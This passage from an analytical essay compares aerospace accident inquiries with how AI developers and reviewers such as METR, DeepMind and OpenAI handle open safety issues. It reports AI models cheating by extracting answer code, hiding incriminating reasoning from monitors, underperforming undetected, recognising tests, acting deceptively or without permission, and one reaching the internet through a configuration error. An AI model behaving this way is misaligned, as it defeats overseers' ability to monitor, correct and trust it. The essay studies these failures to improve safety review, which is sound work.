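Haddon-Cave (2009) noted with approval in *Nimrod Review* that the ministry had accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations. The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently. Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator and the armed services to write safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Those people would probably have known more about the Nimrod than outside consultants did. But a regulator that helps write a safety case should not be the only body that reviews it.

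### Accidents are a biased sample

Commissions don't investigate conditional closures that work, and NASA and the RAF may have closed many other problems on equally thin evidence without anyone getting hurt. Three disasters therefore can't show how often conditional closure fails, or whether another way of handling open issues would have been safer. An important hazard log entry such as H73 is also much easier to pick out after a fire than before one.

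NASA and Thiokol managers made their own selection error on the night before Challenger's launch by comparing only the flights with damaged O-rings. They saw no link between temperature and damage, because damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The Commission included the flights without damage and found field-joint damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. Investigators chose this comparison after the accident, so the figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. But Challenger's joints were at about 31 degrees, far colder than on any earlier flight.

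Bad closures usually do no harm at first, which helps explain why organisations keep making them. All six flights under Mulloy's waivers returned safely, and the left bipod ramp had lost foam at least six times before Columbia's last launch without destroying a shuttle. But six safe outcomes in a row are weak evidence of safety. By the same arithmetic as for the coding agent's clean tests, they are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of disaster as high as 39 per cent each time.

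The objection is also weaker against the classification of faults than against any estimate of how often they occur. Thiokol's letter contradicted the closing entry before Challenger launched, and the deadline for the foam action was already too late when the control board set it, so neither judgement depends on knowing that people later died.

Reviewers can look for falsely closed issues even in projects that have never had an accident. They could draw closed issues at random from a register and trace each one to its evidence, much as researchers counted late confirmatory drug trials without looking only at drugs that had failed. If 60 randomly chosen closures all had adequate evidence, reviewers could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 5 per cent of the closures in a large register were false. The sample would not show how many of the false closures were dangerous, so reviewers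 should also check every closure where a mistake could kill someone.

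## How open issues are handled in AI safety reviews today

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is the best place to start for tracing closed issues in an AI safety review to their evidence. Since 2025 it has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are low. These risk reports work much like safety cases. METR lists and grades each of its objections, and in March 2026 it also listed the objections it had dropped.

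### What METR asked Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that neither Claude Opus 4 nor Opus 4.1 posed a significant risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. Its case rested on three claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

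METR grades issues as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR does not think it affects the main conclusion. A critical issue probably does affect it. METR raised no critical issues in the final review and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and six significant issues. Anthropic then revised its report, and the final version of the review had nine minor and three significant issues. The drop doesn't show how many issues Anthropic resolved, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic had dealt with others in conversation.

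METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that training had put only negligible pressure on the written reasoning. METR could have closed the question there, but it asked for details. Anthropic then looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This matters because Anthropic relies partly on reading that reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and a model under such pressure may learn to leave out the incriminating parts.

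METR had less success in checking the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen those answers, but completed only one interview before finishing the review. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model.

METR's recommendations included better records of incidents, tests of whether models can tell an evaluation from real use, and harder tests that could show the upper limit of what future models can do. METR set no due dates for them, and Anthropic's report did not depend on whether they were carried out.

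### Two reviews of the same report

In 2026 METR began publishing its reviews in pairs. Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February, METR returned a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) therefore has two versions, one for the original report and one for the revised report.

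The revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones. For example, METR had criticised Anthropic for not stating clearly, and preferably in a form that tests could disprove, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Six significant issues remained, most of them about whether Anthropic's tests would detect a model that was hiding bad goals, especially if the model could recognise a test.

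METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. A reviewer deciding before release can't have that evidence, so METR's agreement in March does not show that Anthropic's case would have been strong enough in early February.

METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the March text, and promised another review if the published changes materially affected its opinions. This was a cautious form of conditional closure, because METR had already read the revised argument and was waiting only for its publication. METR also advised readers to rely on the February review, so that review's harsher assessment would stand if Anthropic never published the changes.

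In May, METR reviewed part of another Anthropic report, on the risk of a catastrophe from a model that automates research and development in some field. It judged the argument much less favourably. According to METR (2026), Anthropic relied on a staff survey that was too small, with answer options that were too coarse and questions that were poorly framed. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

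METR again wrote a second review that allowed for expected changes. Even with those changes, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's announcements gave no deadline for either set of revisions, and it is unclear whether Anthropic published them.

ONR would have handled the May case differently, because it does not accept its own calculations as a substitute for the applicant's analysis. METR is not a regulator, and it helped readers to know both that the risk seemed low and that Anthropic had not shown this. But nobody had to repair the argument for the model to stay in use.

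**Issues settled in private**

METR marks some issues as "resolved by private correspondence", meaning that Anthropic gave it information that is not in the public report. One significant issue concerned a scan of Anthropic's training tasks for anything that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic shared more results and explained that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded the issue to minor.

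The label is accurate, and some of this information may be commercially sensitive. However, a later reviewer who sees that METR was satisfied cannot check why. In an issue register, the entry would include the evidence, with restricted access if necessary.

A developer's private answers can raise new concerns for reviewers. Anthropic told METR that one test of the model's ability to do suspicious side tasks unnoticed was flawed, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

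METR's list of dropped issues also shows a limit of reviewing a document, which is that a developer can sometimes resolve an objection by rewording a claim without changing the model. METR had objected to a statement about whether Opus 4.6 tried to obscure what it was doing, because the model often seemed to make excuses for incomplete work. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic revised the report, but kept the observation in its list of clearly misaligned behaviour.

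**What Anthropic could block**

Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could check METR's reviews before publication. It asked for no changes to the October review. In March, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training. Anthropic also had a general power to veto that review, but METR was free to say publicly that it was doing the review, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants to limit such checks to sensitive information in future, and it should, because even an unused veto gives a reviewer a reason to be careful about tone.

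### Questions that came back

The three rounds of review spanned just over six months, and several questions came up more than once.

In October, METR was unsure whether Opus 4 could recognise Anthropic's tests. It rated this doubt as significant and suggested ways to investigate it, but was not too concerned, partly because Opus 4's abilities were very limited. In March, METR raised the same doubt about Opus 4.6 and again asked for an investigation. Opus 4.6 was more capable, and METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide bad goals from the assessment.

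METR had also asked in October for better ways to establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model, with three months of improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after someone followed up with them, and METR could not rule out that the follow-up had put pressure on them. METR recommended more rigorous tests, and in May it objected to survey evidence again.

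In its 2025 report, Anthropic made its conclusion depend on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, because another company's safeguards might be weaker. The 2026 report did not include this condition, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it.

None of this proves that Anthropic neglected the October doubt. Detecting whether a model knows it is being tested is an unsolved research problem, and Anthropic may have done work that it didn't report. But each report started a new list of issues. If a register had carried issues from one model to the next, Anthropic would have had to either record progress on the doubt or explain why it could release a more capable model without progress.

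### Reviewing Google DeepMind's case from outside

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a very skilled person and at least a basic understanding of its own situation to cause such harm. It used test results to argue that Gemini did not have both.

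*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people who each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Without regular contact, the reviewers had to work out for themselves what the system included, who would use it and how it might cause harm. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

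They found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on those particular tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Several defeaters remained unresolved:

- DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose.
- It had not described in practical terms how people would supervise the model.
- It compared supervision of the model with supervision of employees, although an AI can work much faster and produce more than people can check.

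The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. Their first example was a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their second was a bad software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, which is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so neither shows that a saboteur would escape notice, but they do show that a single bad change, which might be all a saboteur needs, can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage.

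The DeepMind reviewers used Assurance 2.0 and followed its rule that, in a safety-critical system, someone must have assessed, communicated and accepted the risk of each unresolved defeater. METR, by contrast, can agree with a conclusion while significant issues remain open. METR was mainly judging whether the conclusion was true, while the DeepMind reviewers were judging whether the case was good enough to act on. Under the Assurance 2.0 rule, Anthropic would have had to resolve the six significant issues with its Opus 4.6 report or record who had accepted each one and why.

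The reviewers credited DeepMind with publishing an unusually explicit case and thought its weaknesses reflected the state of the whole field. They said that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. Instead, their list of defeaters was a first response to a published document, and there was no arrangement for DeepMind to answer it.

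### OpenAI's conditions for training

OpenAI has applied its recent rules to models still in training, when a bad result can stop the work before anyone outside the company uses the model. The rules mostly concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped this kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, and it delayed its largest planned run for longer.

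Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that before going ahead with the run, OpenAI would do smaller training runs and tests to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model acts as its developers intend. This was a real hold point, but its conditions were loose because OpenAI did not say how much more evidence would be enough.

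OpenAI's rule for alarms during training was much more precise. If monitoring suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't do so in time, the company expects them to pause the activity.

On 28 September OpenAI set out broader guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover a model's use after training, inside or outside the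 company.

Some of the proposals would fit into an issue register. Developers would track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further work, which comes close to a closure criterion for the doubt METR repeatedly raised with Anthropic. They would also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the management side in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Staff would record dissent in a pre-mortem, where people explain in advance how a project might fail. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a run. Mowshowitz treats these approvals as vetoes, but they are vetoes only if a run needs all three. He would add the board and some technical staff so that the decision did not rest with one level of management. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted breach as an incident even when its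 safeguards stop the attempt. That seems right, since a blocked attempt is as much evidence of the model's intentions as a successful one.

**The September pause**

Shortly before OpenAI published the guidelines, one of its research models had gained limited internet access through a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

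The report also describes a central system, Control Room, that can stop any research task within 35 seconds. Every task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. If Control Room fails, frontier models stop working until it recovers. This is a better default than many issue registers have, because work cannot continue unnoticed after a fault in the safety system.

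Cutting off a model's internet access makes another escape less likely, but it doesn't show whether the model would misuse that access if it had it. OpenAI kept this restriction in place and explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security justified it. The Insider describes the controls in place after the restart but no result that OpenAI needed before restarting. It is therefore hard to tell whether OpenAI resumed because it had met a condition or because managers thought the new controls were good enough.

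**A review before each stage**

The November account divides a model's life into three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to others. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it knows less about how the model behaves, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. The decisions "may be reviewed" with OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions these bodies see.

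OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes refuse to release a model. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to proceed without permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The case was therefore only a mild test of the review process. A harder test would be a model that was popular with customers but had an unresolved safety issue.

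David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned because he thought AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him urging people to look beyond specific rules and laws to the companies' culture. His criticism matters for the stage reviews because they depend on staff who are willing to say a model isn't ready.

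### Assessors inside the companies

Outside reviewers can get more information by working within a company. After Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, OpenAI's Altman made a matching promise on 12 September 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz describes the terms of these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi).

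| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with models, training data, flagged behaviour and some researchers | Needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish what employees say, unless it can establish the point independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during training, records of tasks and monitoring records | Covers less than METR had proposed |
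| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with models, test results and safety case documents | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers working alongside OpenAI's | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms are the most useful for someone tracking open issues. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine OpenAI and that models have not tried to do so in internal use. It plans two reports, which will list the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits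 the conclusions. Readers will then know that the question is still open, even if they don't learn the answer.

METR can choose its own priorities within the selected training run, but it had wanted to survey misbehaviour broadly, including internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised the assignment's scope as extremely narrow, though he thought the four projects were reasonable as a first step. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

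The more serious complaint is that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement would make it easy to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had seen outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised. The three have a grievance against the company, which fired them, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety project. But they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they know from experience what outsiders need.

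The critics were responding to OpenAI's announcement of the agreements, which offered the assessors some of the internal resources its own researchers have. OpenAI said it had drawn up the rules with the assessors' input, to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and independence, and that no agreed standards for such work existed yet. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz found that plausible, but thought the arrangement fell well short of what Altman had promised.

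The critics are right about the access. Full access may not matter much for a narrow job such as judging the quality of a set of tests. It matters more for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, a job that none of the four has. An assessor with that job could ask whether the company had met its conditions for restarting training in October.

Anthropic had hosted a METR researcher for several weeks before these pledges. According to METR (2026), the researcher played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's planning notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This conclusion depends on models having to plan in writing that monitors can see, an issue METR had raised the year before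 in discussing training pressure.

The right to request an external review may go unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, may ask for an external review of Anthropic's risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report by the time it was published, and that the Trust should at least do so for the next report.

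### Who names the issues and who can stop the work

The table compares these arrangements with five features that a conditional closure needs if anyone is to follow it up.

| | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Review of DeepMind's case | OpenAI's training and stage reviews | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named issues | Yes, graded by severity | Yes, as defeaters | No public list | Specific claims for Apollo, broader topics for the others |
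| Closure criteria | METR judges each answer | Resolve each defeater, or assess and accept its risk | Proposed blocking thresholds for some tests | None announced |
| Dates | None for outstanding work | None | 30 minutes for serious alarms | Length of some projects |
| Public register | Partial, with a list of dropped issues in March 2026 | A single published list | Reports on some incidents | Reports planned, with limits |
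| Power to stop | None | None | Yes, held by the company | None announced |

Outside reviewers publish the issues they raise but have no power to stop development or deployment. OpenAI, which can stop a training run in under a minute, does not publish the issues that would lead it to do so. It has started to release incident reports, and its *Safety Systems* lists six initial cases of misalignment. These reports are valuable, but they cover problems that have already occurred, whereas a register of open issues would also include questions nobody has answered yet.

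At each stage review, OpenAI could fairly easily require a written answer to every significant issue its assessors had raised, and have a named person accept any that remained open. The assessors would not need a veto, but if the company went ahead with issues still open, they could say so publicly and list those issues.

Judging by the reviews so far, this need not take too long. METR's exchange with Anthropic over Opus 4.6 took three weeks. The DeepMind review took three months, mostly because the reviewers worked one day a week. Six people working full time could have done the same four person-months of work in about three weeks.

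A bigger problem is how quickly one model replaces another. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, so Apollo's four-month project could outlast the models it starts with. If Apollo finds a problem in one of them, the entry should stay open until someone at OpenAI has checked whether that model's successor has the same problem.

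## Whether the assumptions behind conditional closure hold for AI

Conditional closure developed for hardware that changes slowly, such as nuclear reactors. A reactor design that spends four years under review is still recognisably the same design at the end, whereas a newer model may replace an AI system during its review. Using conditional closure for AI rests on five assumptions: that reviewers can list and bound the issues, that the system stays the same while someone gathers evidence, that the evidence can settle the question, that the interval before it does so is safe or reversible, and that someone other than the applicant can refuse.

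### Can anyone list the issues?

Reactor engineers work to a "design basis", which *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines as the worst environmental challenges the system must address. The paper describes how engineers of critical systems set out the system's purpose and surroundings, look for circumstances that could lead to harm, and write safety requirements for each hazard. For fuel cladding, the result is a finite set of anticipated faults. A reviewer who conditionally closes a sub-issue can then say which calculations a bad test result would invalidate.

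The developer of a general-purpose model can't complete even the first step, because it doesn't know where people will use the model. One customer might have it summarise medical records, and another might connect it to a payment system. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building applications have to do this analysis instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. The paper adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Some issues will therefore become known only after release.

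*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises a more basic objection. The institute has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. A bridge collapse can kill people, but not a billion of them, and bridge builders can estimate the worst case fairly well. Collman and colleagues argue that frontier AI developers don't know the bounds they are working within. They reviewed five companies' safety frameworks, dating from 2023 to early 2025, and found that none set out a way to estimate the chance of having missed a danger. Anthropic's framework, for instance, named highly persuasive AI as a potential risk but left it out of the company's commitments because nobody understood it well enough. Even if nobody can define an issue yet, it still belongs in a register as an open issue.

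The usual reply is that nuclear hazards were also poorly bounded at first. At Fermi 1, nobody had asked about the metal plate that later came loose. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open, but safety analysts had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Aviation has the same weakness. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from failing to check that a system met its safety requirements. The failures were in the requirements themselves, as when Boeing did not deal with the danger of a single faulty sensor on the 737 MAX.

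No industry can be expected to produce a complete list. But nuclear engineers had an advantage that AI developers lack, because they knew roughly how much radioactive material a reactor contained, and nobody can take a similar inventory of a language model. In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory used crude assumptions to estimate that a severe reactor accident might kill about 3,400 people. Knowing roughly how much material was in the reactor let them make this estimate without knowing how an accident would start.

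Reviewers can also get a bound by narrowing the claim. A coding agent that works on copies of one company's files, with no network connection and no passwords, can do only limited damage however capable it is. The bound comes from the agent's access, so the reviewer doesn't need to know everything the agent could do. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) favour this general direction and want engineers to concentrate on the safe use of AI instead of on "safe AI". The US Federal Aviation Administration provides a precedent, since it certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself. Someone reviewing an AI safety case could likewise close sub-issues only for a particular product in a particular setting, and not for a model in general.

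Another way to narrow a claim is to rely on what a model cannot do. Before February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thought capability tests were enough to rule out certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. This argument gets weaker with each generation of models. By August 2026, OpenAI could no longer make it about cyberattacks, because it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability.

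The first assumption is therefore reasonable for an AI product with tight limits on its access, but much less reasonable for a model that anyone may use for anything. Separate safety cases for each product would also fail to cover someone using a public chatbot to plan an attack, because no product team would have written a case for that use.

### Does the system stay the same?

METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and OpenAI released Astra ten weeks later. A review as quick as METR's three-week exchange with Anthropic would fit into that gap, but one as long as the outside review of DeepMind's case would not. Systems also change between named releases, because developers update models without renaming them and customers add new tools.

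In the invented coding agent example, this can make a closure criterion impossible to meet. The developer still needed 2,397 clean tests, which would take 30 days at 80 a day. If the company supplying the underlying model updates it every four weeks, the count has to restart two days before the tests would finish. The issue would then stay conditionally closed indefinitely, even though everyone followed the plan.

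AI can be tested faster than cladding, which has to spend six years in a reactor. The developer could run the tests in parallel, and at 500 a day it would finish in five days. This works for anything a computer can score quickly, but not for a trial of whether a model helps novices make a weapon, or for evidence from weeks of public use, which METR relied on when it agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6.

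A reviewer can also let a conclusion carry over to later models on stated conditions. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR started from its earlier finding on GPT-5. It had judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from a model copying itself and running without permission. METR extended this finding to the newer model for two reasons:

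- It found no changes critical to risk in the model's architecture, in what training rewarded, or in its "affordances", meaning what it is able to access and do.
- The model's time horizon was in line with the existing trend. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. METR estimated it at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

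An issue register could use the same idea. A conditional closure would cover successor models until the architecture, the training incentives or the access changed, or until the time horizon passed a stated limit. These conditions would have mattered within a year. METR's lowest time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about four times as long as its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Astra then used "looped Transformers", in which information passes repeatedly through the same parts of the network before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that the change alarmed several safety experts. It is debatable whether the change was critical to risk, but a reviewer would have had to address that question before extending an old conclusion to Astra.

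Conditions cover only the changes that someone thought to list. A short validity period helps catch others, because the closure lapses after, say, three months even if nobody has noticed anything new. This requires more reviewing, and renewal could become a habit, as it did with the O-ring waivers. At each renewal, the reviewer should at least record what they checked again.

A safety case can also change with the system. The coding agent's case might assume that no more than 5 per cent of its tasks touch live payments. If the logs show 8 per cent, the claim that depends on this assumption is no longer supported and the sub-issue reopens automatically. OpenAI already gathers some of the data such a case would need. It says it monitors all work that Astra does with tools for outside users for signs that the model is acting against its developers' intentions. But live measurement copes better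 with changes in use than with a new model, which may fail in ways that nobody has arranged to measure.

If the safety case began with the design, as Feakins and colleagues want, managers would have to consider early whether, for example, a more capable architecture is worth having if it makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. This alone would not slow the pace of new models, but the reviewer would learn about a new architecture while it could still be changed.

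### Can the promised evidence settle the question?

A closure criterion is useful only if the reviewer can believe the result. For AI models, that has become harder to take for granted.

**Models that recognise tests**

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell a test from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether the exchange arose from a genuine need or someone had constructed it to probe the model. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

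Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models they tested had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest closed model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC overall.

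These figures are less exact than they look. A fixed set of questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately. Every model rated the real conversations written by one Claude model as the most lifelike, and which model wrote a conversation explained about 11 per cent of the variation in the scores. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

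The more important caveat is that Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested. They treat the results as an upper limit on recognition, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly. They did not measure whether models act on what they recognise. But they cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on safety tests by altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test, so it would be unwise to assume that recognition makes no difference.

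Suppose the coding agent recognises 80 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those. This percentage is invented and can't be calculated from an AUROC. Of 2,995 clean tests, only 599 are evidence of how the agent behaves when it thinks the work is real. They support an upper bound of about 1 in 200 on its failure rate, five times the target. The developer would need 14,975 clean tests to get 2,995 that the agent had not recognised, and no number would be enough if it recognised all of them.

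So the criterion should require tests that the agent is unlikely to recognise. The developer should also report how recognisable the tests are, which Li and colleagues recommend as standard practice. This gives a reviewer grounds to reject a clean result from tests that any recent model would recognise, though it doesn't remove the doubt.

**A measurement that depends on the scoring**

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

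| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not regard any of these measurements as robust. If a closure criterion had required a horizon of less than 40 hours, the model would have passed under the first method and failed under the other two. It isn't obvious which method is right. A model that breaks into the answer key hasn't done the task, so scoring the attempt as a failure seems fair, but that may understate the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly. Before anyone sees the results, a criterion for AI tests has to specify how cheating will be treated.

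METR still concluded, from other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That was a sensible judgement about what was probably true, but the measurement that should have settled the question did not. The trend is least helpful when a model makes a sudden jump, which is when a reviewer most needs the measurement.

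**Reasoning that is harder to monitor**

When OpenAI released Astra, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI said these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide. It found no sign of secret messages within ordinary text, and it considered Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor.

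One of its reasons was a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or worse detection. Suppose an older model and a newer one each misbehave 100 times. If the monitors catch 80 per cent of the older model's misbehaviour but only 40 per cent of the newer model's, the count falls from 80 flags to 40 even though the newer model misbehaves just as often. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so the improvement is probably at least partly real, though a model that recognises tests might do well on those too.

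METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not check whether a model had done so, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A criterion such as "no more than ten serious flags a month" therefore also needs a test of the monitors, for instance planting known violations and counting how many the monitors catch.

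**What tests can establish**

Even with honest models and perfect monitors, there is a limit to what testing can show. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, critical systems in aviation typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. By the rule used for the coding agent, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion tests without a failure, or more than eight years at a million tests a day. Aircraft engineers don't need that many tests because they understand almost completely how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think such understanding is not currently feasible for machine learning.

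Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some of which engineers can verify by conventional means. For example, a guard program that blocks every command containing a password until a person approves it is short enough to check line by line. Promised evidence about that program can settle the open issue even though nobody understands the agent. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this method is limited for self-driving cars, because a guard that has to recognise other vehicles needs AI itself. A guard that has to recognise dangerous biological advice has much the same problem.

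### Is the interval safe or reversible?

An AI developer has fewer stages at which it can safely wait for test results than the builder of a reactor not yet loaded with fuel.

| Stage | What the developer can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stop the run and delete the model | An attack the model has already made on an outside system |
| Internal use | Withdraw the model from staff | Flaws it has already introduced into other software or later models |
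| Access through the developer's servers | Cut users off or block certain requests | Harm already done and information already given out |
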